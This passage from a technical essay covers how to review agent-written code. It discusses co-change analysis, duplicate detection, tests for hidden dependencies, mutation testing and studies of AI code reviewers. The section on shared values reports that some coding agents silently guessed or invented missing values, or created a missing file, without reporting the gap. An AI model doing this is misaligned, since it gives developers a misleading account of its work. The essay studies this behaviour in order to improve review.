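Hereiz and colleagues found an example of this in pull requests to Claude Code plugins. Of the pull requests that changed an agent's definition, 56.6% also changed a skill, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task. The lift was only 0.78, because about 73% of all pull requests changed a skill anyway. Agent definitions and commands, which are prompts that users start by name, had a lower confidence of 32.7% but a higher lift of 1.40. This link was real, because the files mention each other by name and a developer who renames one has to edit the other.

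Very large commits cause false alarms too. If somebody reformats 400 files in one commit, every pair of them appears to have changed together. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi therefore excluded from their experiments any commit that changed more than 30 files.

Even a high lift can't show that one change required the other. Hereiz and colleagues read 64 pull requests in which a script and an instruction file from the same skill had both changed. In 50 of them (78%), the script change was the reason for the instruction edit, and in the other 14 the two edits were unrelated. Blocking merges on co-change alone would therefore stop a lot of good changes, so it makes more sense to show the result to the reviewer as a question.

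### Looking for similar commits

Simple counting works badly for files with few past commits and for files that change along with almost everything. GitCF, Kitabayashi and Kobayashi's tool, finds past commits that resemble the current change and suggests the files those commits touched. It combines two similarity scores. One compares the files that the commits changed, with less weight on files that change all the time. The other compares words from the commit messages and from names in the changed code.

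In one example, a developer on Apache's HBase database raised the version of the Thrift library in the project's main `pom.xml`, but overlooked a rule in `hbase-thrift/pom.xml` about that version. The main file had changed along with many others, so an existing method based on which files changed together ranked the overlooked file seventh. GitCF ranked it second, probably because words such as "version" and "thrift" helped it find earlier upgrades.

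The full test used 543 commits from 17 Apache projects in which someone had forgotten a file and a later commit supplied the missing change. GitCF's first ten suggestions included a forgotten file in 40.3% of cases, compared with 32.2% for the best existing method. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi picked the settings that scored best on these same commits, which probably raised GitCF's score a little. Because every commit was incomplete, the test didn't measure how often GitCF would raise a false alarm about a complete change.

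GitCF's advantage was largest in projects with shorter histories, but even these had about 5,000 commits, more than many teams have. Each search took less than 30 seconds, so a team could run one on every pull request.

### What history and run-time analysis each find

Another approach is to run the program's tests and record which functions call each other or use the same data in memory. *Caprese* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) combines this run-time analysis with co-change in a tool for JavaScript programs that run on Node.js. Given the functions a developer has changed, the tool ranks other functions that the change might affect. The evaluation used 100 past changes to ten open-source applications, and two people judged which functions were relevant.

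The two methods mostly found different functions. Of the relevant functions in the tool's first 60 suggestions, on average 34.5% came only from history, 42.9% only from run-time analysis, and 22.6% from both. Run-time analysis missed duplicated code, shared names, links through an external resource, and any code that the tests didn't run. History missed dependencies between pieces of code that no past commit had changed together, and it included accidental pairs and links that no longer existed.

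The share of suggestions that were relevant depended on how far down the list a reviewer reads:

| Method | First 5 suggestions | First 60 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| History | 51% | 42% |
| Run-time analysis | 65% | 29% |
| Both combined | 57% | 34% |

A reviewer with time for only a few suggestions would do best with run-time analysis. Combining the methods finds dependencies that each would miss alone, but the combined list was not the most accurate at either list length. The study was small, and Tavakoli and Alimadadi didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. They also let the tool learn from commits made after the changes it was analysing. A reviewer wouldn't have those commits, so the figures for history are probably too high.

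For the shop, history is the better method for finding the export mapping, because the tax rate reaches the export through the database. Neither method would find that the revenue report depends on the nightly job's schedule, because that schedule is stored outside the repository.

### How agents handle values that files share

Agents have trouble with these dependencies too. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents and other tools could predict which files developers had changed to fix 105 multi-file issues. The agents and tools all largely missed newly created files and explanatory documentation. Documentation often has to change along with the code, but nothing in the code links to it.

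*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can't find a value that several files share. Each task had eight groups of three files. Each group depended on a random value that the agent couldn't import and had to write out in full. The import graph showed only 40% of the links between the files. When the researchers removed the values for some groups, the agent failed the tests for those groups and usually passed all the others. The median run passed 32 tests with no values missing, and eight fewer for every two values removed, down to 0 with all eight missing. There were only six runs for each number of missing values, but the results varied very little.

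How the agents handled missing values matters more for review. When all eight values were missing, Claude Code reported the problem in 8 of 8 runs with Opus, but in only 2 of 8 with Sonnet. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 didn't report it in any of its 8 runs, and produced a wrong migration each time. Some agents guessed the value, and Claude Code with Haiku created the missing file in 3 of 8 runs. So if a pull request contains a fixed value, such as a tax rate or a status name, the reviewer should ask where the agent got it.

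Mohammadi and colleagues also tried splitting a job among several agents. On a migration whose files had to agree with each other, Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 runs when it split the work and in 3 of 3 when it didn't. Claude succeeded in 1 of 6 runs with splitting and 1 of 3 without. On a set of unrelated fixes, both succeeded in every run, with or without splitting. Splitting the work may do harm only when the parts depend on each other, but with three to six runs per condition, these differences could easily be chance. The researchers call this part exploratory.

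### Copies without a history

The revenue report's copy of the tax table, dependency (d), is in a new file. No past commit has changed it together with checkout's table, so co-change can't connect them. Later commits may not reveal the link either. If the team updates checkout's table next year and forgets the copy, the history will show one file changing without the other, which will make them look unrelated.

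The reviewer has to search for duplicated code instead. For a table of countries, a text search is often enough:

```
git grep -l --all-match -e '"LU"' -e '"MT"'

checkout/tax_rates.py
exports/tax_codes.py
reports/tax_rates.py
```

This lists every file that mentions both Luxembourg and Malta. Searching for a rate would be less reliable, because checkout might store Germany's as `0.19` and the report might store it as `1.19`. Copy detectors such as PMD's CPD look for long stretches of matching code, so they can find a function that somebody pasted with few changes. They are much less likely to find one that an agent has rewritten from scratch.

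Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure this second kind of duplication. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They scored each pull request by the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any function already in the project, where 1 is a perfect match. They left out functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

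Across 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. The agents' average was 1.87 times as high, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The score measures similarity, so 0.2867 doesn't mean that agents duplicated 29% of their code. A pull request with more new functions also has more chances of a close match, and Huang and colleagues didn't adjust for this. Their result is evidence that agents reused less existing code than people did in this project, but the ratio may be different in others.

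Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a larger set of Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Those on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than those on people's, and slightly more joy and sadness. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so the duplication builds up unnoticed. That could be true, but they didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates. Reviewers may simply be calmer when correcting a machine than when arguing with a colleague.

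Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named something in the repository outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because the program used to detect these references misses many of them. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, on both agents' and people's pull requests.

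A search for duplicates is probably most useful late in a long piece of work, because agents seem to read less of the existing code as they go, and they can't choose to reuse a function they haven't read. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents given a series of requests in the same repository read 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request, but only 35.4% for the fifth.

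### Recording the pair

When a reviewer finds two files that must agree, a comment can turn that knowledge into an automatic check. Chromium's *How to use Gerrit IfThisThenThat Lint to keep files in sync* describes a pair of markers that developers put around a block of code. In the shop's tax table, they would look like this:

```python
# LINT.IfChange
RATES = {"DE": 0.19, "LU": 0.17, "MT": 0.18}
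# LINT.ThenChange(exports/tax_codes.py)
```

If a change touches the block but not the other file, the checker reports it. Google's Fuchsia project uses the same markers, and according to Fuchsia's *Presubmit checks*, a violation blocks the change. The checker works with Gerrit, a code review system, so a team on GitHub would need a similar tool or a short script. Unlike warnings based on a confidence of 0.85, the markers work from the first day and don't flag files that only happened to change together. But they show only that somebody edited both files, so the edit to the second could still be wrong.

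Chromium warns that the markers shouldn't replace tests or the removal of duplicates, so the revenue report's duplicate tax table should still be removed. The export mapping has to stay because it holds the accountants' codes, which checkout doesn't need, so the markers are worth adding there.

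## Tests that expose hidden assumptions

A search can find the copied tax table, but nothing in the repository shows that the revenue report depends on the nightly job. A test can reveal that dependency by running the report before the job finishes.

### The report before the nightly job

The agent's tests can't do this because their mock always returns settled orders. The following test uses a real database and leaves the last day of January unsettled:

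```python
def test_report_before_nightly_job(db):
    for day in range(1, 32):
        status = "settled" if day < 31 else "paid"
        db.add(Order(total=119, country="DE", status=status,
                     paid_on=date(2026, 1, day)))

    page = revenue_page(db, "2026-01")

    assert page.total is None
    assert page.warning == "The nightly job hasn't finished."
```

The test sets up the database as it would look at nine on 1 February if an engineer had moved the job to noon. It contains one German order for each day of January, at €119 with tax and €100 without, so the correct revenue is €3,100. The agent's report counts only the 30 settled orders and shows €3,000 with no warning, so the test fails. In a month with €500,000 of revenue, missing one day would understate revenue by about €16,100.

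To write the last two lines, the author has to decide what the page should do when the job is late and how the page can detect that. An unsettled order doesn't prove that the job is late, because the payment provider may have rejected the payment. The simplest fix is probably for the job to record the last day it has finished processing, so the page can compare that date with the end of the month. The test would then set the recorded date to 30 January.

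The test won't fail when somebody moves the job, because it doesn't read the schedule. But the accounts department will see a warning at nine instead of a total that is 3% too low.

This test is cheap to run. The hard part is thinking of it, so it helps to have a list of situations to try.

### Slow, absent and outdated services

Anything outside the new code can be slow, unavailable or out of date. A mock can simulate these failures by waiting longer than the caller's time limit, raising a connection error, or returning yesterday's data. The test then checks that the program reports a problem instead of showing a plausible wrong answer.

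Outdated data deserves the most attention because the other two failures usually cause a visible error. Testing with an answer of an unexpected size is also useful. Cloudflare's routing software could handle at most 200 features, so a test with a file of 201 would have exposed the crash before it affected customers.

These tests can be slow if they really wait, so developers usually shorten the time limit or fake the clock. The number of tests also grows quickly, since four outside services with three kinds of failure each need twelve tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* calls for guidance on mocks in agents' configuration files. The shop could add a line to `AGENTS.md` that requires at least one failing version of every mocked service.

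### Random order and isolation

Tests can also depend on each other. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a paper on a tool for repairing unreliable tests, describes order-dependent tests, whose results depend on shared state changed by tests that ran before them.

Suppose the report's tests shared a database with the other tests. The tests in `test_orders.py` would run before those in `test_reports.py`, and one of them might run the nightly job and leave its orders settled. The report's tests would then pass only because that test had run first. If the tests ran in random order, the report's tests would sometimes fail, which would reveal the dependency even if nobody had thought of it.

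The plugin pytest-randomly makes Python's usual test runner shuffle the tests on every run and print a number that developers can use to repeat the order. Shuffling adds almost no time, but running every test in its own process is slower. If the program takes three seconds to start, separate processes add 42 seconds for the report's 14 tests but 100 minutes for a suite of 2,000, so it makes more sense to run only new tests this way.

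Some tests fail at random for reasons other than test order. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) mentions one in which GPT-4o gave an object's property a random value. To check whether order is the cause, a developer can run the failing test several times by itself. If the result is always the same alone but differs in the full suite, the order is the likely cause.

### Contract tests and the tests of dependent code

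A contract test checks what one component promises another, and it runs against both sides. Suppose the billing developers replace `_net_amount` with a public function that subtracts refunds but not card fees. They can put this promise in billing's own tests:

```python
def test_revenue_report_needs_amount_before_card_fees():
    order = Order(total=120, refunds=20, card_fee=2)
    assert billing.net_amount(order) == 100
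```

If somebody later makes the function subtract card fees, it will return €98 and billing's tests will fail before the merge. The developer can see from the test's name which other code needs the old behaviour. The report's tests should use the same order and answer as billing's test wherever they replace billing with a mock.

If the two sides are separate services, a tool such as Pact can save the requests and expected responses from the caller's tests in a file. The provider's tests then replay those requests against the real service. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) instead generates test data from a service's specification. Ordinary specifications leave out too much for thorough testing, so the paper adds a language for stating properties of the interface. For the shop, one property might be that refunds never exceed an order's total.

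Contract tests run quickly because they don't need both systems running at once. But they cover only the promises that somebody wrote down, and each promise limits what the billing developers can change. A contract should therefore include only what the report needs.

Without a contract, the billing developers can run the tests of all the code that uses billing. They can find that code by following the import graph backwards. In a single repository, running the whole suite is enough. With several repositories, somebody has to install the changed version in each dependent project and run its tests. The Rust project does this on a large scale with Crater, which can take days to build and test thousands of published packages with a proposed version of the compiler.

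This approach can find reliance on behaviour that nobody promised, but only if the dependent tests use the real component and not a mock.

### New tests on old code

A reviewer can also run the new tests on the old code. A test that fails there and passes on the new code checks something the change introduced. A test that passes on both may be too general to detect the change, or it may be worth keeping because it protects behaviour that should stay the same. If a test fails on the new code, either its expected result is wrong or the code has a mistake.

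*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that gets this comparison as feedback while it writes tests. With GPT-5-mini, the agent wrote at least one test that failed on the old code and passed on the new for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%). With the older GPT-4o, it did so for 62.0%. However, the agent treats the changed code as the specification, so given the revenue report, it could easily write a test that expects €3,000.

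The comparison takes one extra test run, but it isn't informative for a completely new feature. All 14 of the report's tests fail on the old version only because the report doesn't exist there. A reviewer has to break the new code on purpose to find out what the tests check.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a program puts small deliberate faults into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. The result is a score:

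mutation score = faults that the tests detect ÷ faults that change the program's behaviour

Here is a simplified version of the report's calculation:

```python
def revenue(orders):
    result = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.status == "settled" and order.total > 0:
            result += order.total / (1 + order.rate)
    return result
```

One test uses a single settled order of €119 and expects €100. Another uses two settled orders and one that is only paid, each of €119, and expects €200. A mutation tool might make these six edits:

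| Fault | Test with one order | Test with three orders |
|---|---|---|
| `/` becomes `*` | Detects it | Detects it |
| `1 +` becomes `1 -` | Detects it | Detects it |
| `==` becomes `!=` | Detects it | Detects it |
| `+=` becomes `=` | Misses it | Detects it |
| `and` becomes `or` | Misses it | Detects it |
| `> 0` becomes `>= 0` | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour |

The last edit doesn't count, because an order of €0 adds nothing to the total either way. The first test scores 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and the second scores 5 ÷ 5 = 100%. The undetected faults are more useful than the score. For example, the first test still passes when `and` becomes `or` and the report counts unsettled orders, so it doesn't check that the report leaves them out.

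Tools can't reliably recognise edits that don't change the program's behaviour, so somebody has to look through the edits that the tests didn't catch. Mutation testing can also be slow, because the tests run once for every fault. With 200 faults, a two-second suite takes under seven minutes, but a ten-minute suite takes over 33 hours. Putting faults only in the changed lines and running only the relevant tests is usually best. Mutation testing tools for Python include mutmut and cosmic-ray.

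Even a score of 100% is weak evidence about structure, because the faults are in the new code and the tests check only how that code behaves. Suppose the tool changes Germany's rate in the report's copied tax table. The test with a German order fails, so the fault counts as detected. The copied table therefore raises the score, even though it shouldn't exist.

A reviewer can get around this by putting the fault in the code that the report is supposed to use. On a temporary branch, they change Germany's rate in checkout from 19% to 21% and run the report. An order of €119 should now give €98.35. If it still gives €100, the report isn't using checkout's table.

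### How good agents' tests are

Studies of tests written by agents disagree, and two benchmarks from 2026 are pessimistic.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks. The tests had to pass on working code, fail when a stub that did nothing replaced that code, and cover every case the experts had marked as essential. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 44% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 39%, each running in its own company's coding agent.

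Many of the failures with the stub happened because the assertions, the lines of a test that check its result, were too weak. In one task, the code handled incoming mail and the stub always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result is also 0, so its test passed on the stub. A test with unread messages that the code should mark as read would have failed on the stub. The agents mostly tested what a function should do and rarely tested what it shouldn't do or what should stay unchanged, although hidden dependencies often break those expectations.

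*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) asked agents to write whole test suites for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. The researchers made an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best suites. About 96% of its tests were valid, but they detected only 55.5% of the faults. Each program cost $10.56 and took 37 minutes. GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1% of the faults, and each program cost $2.18 and took 12 minutes.

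The agents often didn't test combinations of inputs. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so its tests didn't expose the fault.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) reports more positive results. Leith compared human-written tests from Django and pandas with tests from Extractor, a reverse-engineering tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote under Leith's direction. When Leith undid the code change that came with each test, 96.6% of Extractor's tests failed as they should, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for pandas. When the changed code contained small faults, the detection rates were 53.2% for Extractor, 48.0% for Django and 45.0% for pandas.

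*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* also found that some tests written by agents are useful. When 1,962 faults were inserted into agents' patches for 271 tasks, the agents' own tests detected 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. Tests that agents had added or strengthened detected some faults that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total.

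Other studies found smaller differences. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests had an average mutation score of 75%, compared with 57% for human-written tests and 55% for Codex's. But the human-written tests detected an average of 3.43 faults per test, compared with 0.24 for Claude's. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests to Java projects and found that tests added with an agent's help more often checked a result, though most of its comparisons varied considerably between projects. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) found roughly as many test smells (patterns that make tests harder to trust or maintain) with an agent's help as without it.

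The four main studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement:

| Study | Fault | What the tests had to cover | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | A stub replaces the code | Every essential case | Experts' list |
| Egashira and colleagues | One broken requirement | A whole program | A suite that detects every fault |
| Leith | A small edit or an undone change | The change that came with the test | Human-written tests |
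| *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* | A small edit | One bug fix | Existing tests and the benchmark's tests |

How good a score looks depends on the standard it is compared with. Egashira and colleagues kept only faults that their reference suite could detect, so that suite automatically scores 100%. They didn't measure how many of the faults human testers would find. Leith's 53.2% looks good only because Django and pandas scored lower. Leith also cites research showing that mutation scores are only weakly related to finding real bugs when test suites are the same size. It therefore seems better to compare scores within one study than to treat any percentage as a pass mark. Low scores can still help a reviewer decide where to look. Leith found defects in 5 of the 42 lowest-scoring Extractor tests and in none of the 25 highest-scoring ones.

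Missing tests are another likely reason for the gap. Leith mostly scored tests one at a time, so untested cases didn't lower the result, whereas they did in TestSuiteBench. But this may not fully explain the gap, because Extractor's full suite detected 58.8% of faults and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django detected 58.3%. Perhaps people also leave out a lot of cases.

When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program, its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A lack of information about the program therefore doesn't seem to explain the low scores in TestSuiteBench.

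The over-editing study's conditions favoured agents, because it included only patches that had already solved the task and the existing tests had not been written for the new code. The model also matters. In Quay, a Red Hat project, Leith found critical flaws in 10.3% of tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, and in 3.7% of tests by newer models. AI agents scored the tests, and humans checked the critical cases.

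On this evidence, a single test from a recent agent is often about as good as a person's, but a reviewer should expect the suite to leave some combinations and failures untested. None of the four studies covered faults in a manifest, a schedule or a neighbouring module, so they don't show how well agents test for undocumented dependencies.

### Who should write the tests

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) found that when an agent running on GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test in the same run, both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 10.6%. The study attributes the difference to a shared misinterpretation. Difficult bugs might also cause both errors, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

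In 80 of the 166 tasks where the fix was wrong, the agent's test was valid but too weak. It failed on the original bug and passed on the correct fix, but it also passed on the agent's wrong fix, so the agent stopped.

The study also gave the fixing agent tests that other tools had written separately, which helped only when the tests were good. Strict tests, which rejected most wrong fixes, raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. Tests that only reproduced the symptom made no difference, and tests that rejected the correct fix lowered the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%.

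It also helps to write some tests before the code, so the author can't copy the code's assumptions into them. Agents seldom seem to do this. In the over-editing study, agents wrote all the tests after the last necessary code edit in 52% of the patches that had tests. Only 8.7% of the agents' work records showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards.

A second agent may add less than hoped. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of three models and detected 59% of faults, compared with 54% for the best model alone. All three models had the same specification, and a second agent given the shop's original issue would have no information about the nightly job either.

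It is reasonable to have people who know the system describe the situations, and to have an agent that hasn't seen the new code turn them into tests. The coding agent can add its own tests but shouldn't change the other agent's tests without approval. For example, an operations engineer who has never seen the report's code could ask what the report shows when `settle-orders` is late, and an agent could turn that question into the January test in a few minutes.

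## What AI reviewers catch and miss

On many teams, an AI reviewer now reads each change before a person does. The reviewer is one or more language models that comment on the pull request. It can follow imports, search for copied code and run small experiments, so it could in principle find three of the revenue report's four dependencies. The fourth depends on a schedule outside the repository, so the best the reviewer can do is comment with the question that the operations engineer asked about `settle-orders`.

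### From the diff to a posted comment

According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, which summarises an October 2026 post by Anthropic's Claude Code team, the team uses a version of Code Review, Anthropic's AI reviewer, that checks the diff against the whole repository and the purpose stated in the pull request.

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review*, several agents read the change at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security holes. Some findings are wrong, so other agents check each one against how the code behaves. On the Claude Code team, these agents vote, and the reviewer posts a finding only if enough of them agree. It puts each comment on the relevant line and labels it "Important", "Nit" (a minor point) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was there before the change).

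This filter reduces false alarms, but it could also remove comments about undocumented dependencies. By default, Code Review focuses on bugs that would break production, and in the revenue report example nothing breaks on the day of the merge. The Claude Code team's reviewer also drops findings that are only about style or tidying, and it could easily mistake "use checkout's tax rates instead of a copy" for one of these. A comment about the nightly job is even more likely to be removed, because the checking agents have no code to check it against.

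### Anthropic's own figures

Most of the published figures on Code Review come from Anthropic, which sells it. According to the company's March announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), 16% of Anthropic's pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and 54% did once Code Review ran on nearly all of them. Code Review found issues in 84% of changes of over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

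In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine, but Code Review warned that it would break authentication. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. In another case, Code Review found an old bug next to the code that an outside customer was changing.

These examples are encouraging, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The announcement doesn't define "substantive", and the rise to 54% measures how many pull requests get comments, not how many bugs the comments prevent. The 1% is not a false alarm rate, since it leaves out bad comments that developers ignored instead of giving a thumbs down. The share of findings that engineers acted on would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

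A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. A team can run it once per pull request or after every push. If an agent pushes its first version and then three corrections, reviewing every push costs $60 to $100.

In November 2026, Anthropic made Code Review part of a larger product, Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that teams can now choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository. Claude Ship adds two agents, both in beta. PR Steward repairs failing checks, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers raise. Claude Approvals approves changes under a policy that the team writes, so some changes can merge without a person approving them. After every push, PR Steward comments on what it changed and how to undo it, which should make it easier to notice a repair that deleted a feature. ITPro's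 *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Anthropic says that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests per month in September as in June, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has checked these figures independently. The lower share may not mean fewer reverts. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 changes in June would be 50 reverts, while reverting 3% of 2,000 changes in September would be 60. AI review is only one part of the team's process, so the figures can't show how much it contributed.

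The revert rate is a poor measure for undocumented dependencies. If the shop merged the revenue report in June and nothing broke before somebody removed pandas in November, the merge would count as a success until then.

### How developers respond to the comments

Outside evidence on AI reviewers is less favourable, though it also has problems. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,109 reviewed pull requests from a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Only review bots had commented on 281 of them. Projects merged 45.2% of these, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 similar pull requests on which only people had commented.

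The gap doesn't show that the bots reviewed badly. A project may leave a pull request to a bot because nobody there cares much about it. A good reviewer would also lower the merge rate by catching bad changes. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it raised an issue such as a crash, a security hole or an architectural problem, and they identified these comments mainly by keywords. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful by this measure. They conclude that noise contributed to the closures, but they didn't score the comments on the 127 pull requests that projects merged, which might have been just as noisy. The most frequent bot among the 98 was GitHub's Advanced Security,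 which mainly posts the results of security scans, so the finding isn't only about language models.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two larger studies. Zhong and colleagues examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, covering periods when people reviewed alone, when language models assisted them and when agents took part. Under some patterns of adoption, projects with agents reached decisions faster, but review quality was no better. Lin and colleagues examined 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that developers rejected 56.3% of its comments.

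That is far from Anthropic's 1%, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the comments that developers rejected in Lin and colleagues' study were wrong, while others repeated an earlier point, were out of scope or conflicted with the project's usual practice. A correct but useless comment could therefore count as a rejection in that study but not as an error in Anthropic's figure. A team that wants its own figure could record for a month which comments led to code changes.

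AI reviewers can also misdirect their effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. It makes more sense to restrict what the reviewer may comment on than what it may read, because it can't find a second tax table without reading old code.

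### What the agent's work record adds

The log of an agent's messages, commands and results might show assumptions the agent made that the diff doesn't show. Luo and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers find more problems when they have this log.

One example comes from cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data, such as dictionaries, into typed objects. Developers can register a hook, a function of their own that cattrs should call whenever it builds an object of a certain type. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to add a mode that keeps an object's valid fields when other fields fail to convert. The agent wrote in its record that it would add this mode beside the existing code and that the new code would still call registered hooks.

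The AI reviewer checked this assumption with a small experiment. It registered a hook for the type `Inner` that always returns `Inner(999)`, whatever the input, and then converted the text "1" with both the old method and the new one. The old method returned `Inner(999)`, but the new one returned `Inner(1)` because it had bypassed the hook. `Inner(1)` looks like a correct conversion, so someone reading only the diff might not have thought to try this.

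To measure the benefit, Luo and colleagues needed changes with known problems. They had three agents attempt 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, which gave them 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with a correct solution and wrote comments on the problems it found, 882 in all. These synthetic comments served as the answer key. Recall is the share of them that a reviewer also raised:

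recall = reference comments that the reviewer matched ÷ all reference comments

Luo and colleagues tried a similar method on 100 pull requests that humans had reviewed, and it recovered about 81% of the reviewers' comments. This was a fairly easy test because the method worked from the merged code, which probably already included changes the reviewers had asked for.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did the reviewing, through two different tools, without seeing the correct solution. With three coding agents and two tools, there were six set-ups, and the recall figures below are averages across them:

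| What the reviewer had | Recall | Median cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff and repository | 23.03% | $0.36–0.56 | 1.9–2.4 minutes |
| Full work record as well | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Only the messages from the record | 29.03% | $0.45–0.60 | 1.9–2.9 minutes |
| Evidence-linked summary of the record | 30.35% | $1.13–2.06 | 3.2–7.1 minutes |

The full record helped in only four of the six set-ups. Reviewers opened about 10% of its text, so they may have missed useful entries among long command outputs.

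For the evidence-linked summary, the reviewer writes a list of questions before it opens the code. Each question cites an entry in the record and names a place in the code, a case that might fail and a quick check. In the record of a task for FastAPI, a Python web framework, a test of which setting takes precedence had failed and then passed after a repair, so the reviewer tested the same rule with nested settings. It found that the code stored an unset option as "off", so turning the option on at the outer level had no effect.

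The summary helped most with serious problems. For the 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation had failed the benchmark's tests, recall rose from 22.9% to 40.4%. Reviewers with the summary wrote only about 2.5% more comments than those without the record, so the gain didn't come from commenting more. But Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the comments were correct.

The comparison also favours the work record because the reviewers that received it got the task description too, while those with only the diff and repository did not. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the change was supposed to do, which a reviewer can normally learn from the issue. A fairer comparison would give every reviewer the issue.

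Even with the summary, reviewers missed about 70% of the reference comments. The missed comments may not all have described faults, because the correct solution is only one valid design. Still, a review with no findings is weak evidence that a change has no problems.

If a team keeps work records, giving the reviewer only the agent's messages from them seems a good place to start. This raised average recall by 6 percentage points and the median cost by at most 14 cents. For the revenue report, a message such as "dateutil is already installed, so I'll use it" would give the reviewer an assumption to check. The team should first remove passwords and other restricted material, since a record can contain anything the agent read.

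### When two reviewers miss the same problems

With recall this low, adding a second reviewer is an obvious idea. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same problems:

share that escapes both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of problems and the second misses 50%. If their misses are independent, the second misses half of what the first missed, so 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the problems escape. If the second misses everything the first missed, 40% escape and the second review catches nothing new.

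Luo and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. GPT-5.5's code reviewed through Codex had 355 reference comments. The reviewer with the summary missed 226 of them, and the reviewer with only the diff and repository missed 256, or about 72%. If the misses were independent, both reviewers would have missed about 163 of the same comments (226 × 0.72), but they both missed 198. The reviewer without the summary therefore found 28 of the problems that the other had missed, instead of the expected 63.

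The same model did both reviews, which could explain some of this overlap. But some problems are hard for any reviewer to find, so two different models would probably miss some of the same ones too.

The overlap could be worse when one model is both author and reviewer. Most problems left in a change are ones its author failed to notice, and a reviewer with the same habits may miss them too. This arrangement is common. For example, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* calls Claude the company's "primary creator and reviewer" of code.

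There is some evidence that AI reviewers miss more problems in their own code. In Luo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing from the diff and repository, recovered 16–17% of the reference comments on its own code, compared with 24–28% on code by the other two models. However, its own code had only 185 reference comments, against 355 and 342 for the others, so the remaining problems may have been harder to find. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* found a similar pattern in tests: an agent's fix and its test were both wrong more often than would be expected if the errors were independent.

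paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, reports on 51 occasions in the developer's own logs when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. On 29 of them, it found a serious bug. These are one person's logs, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

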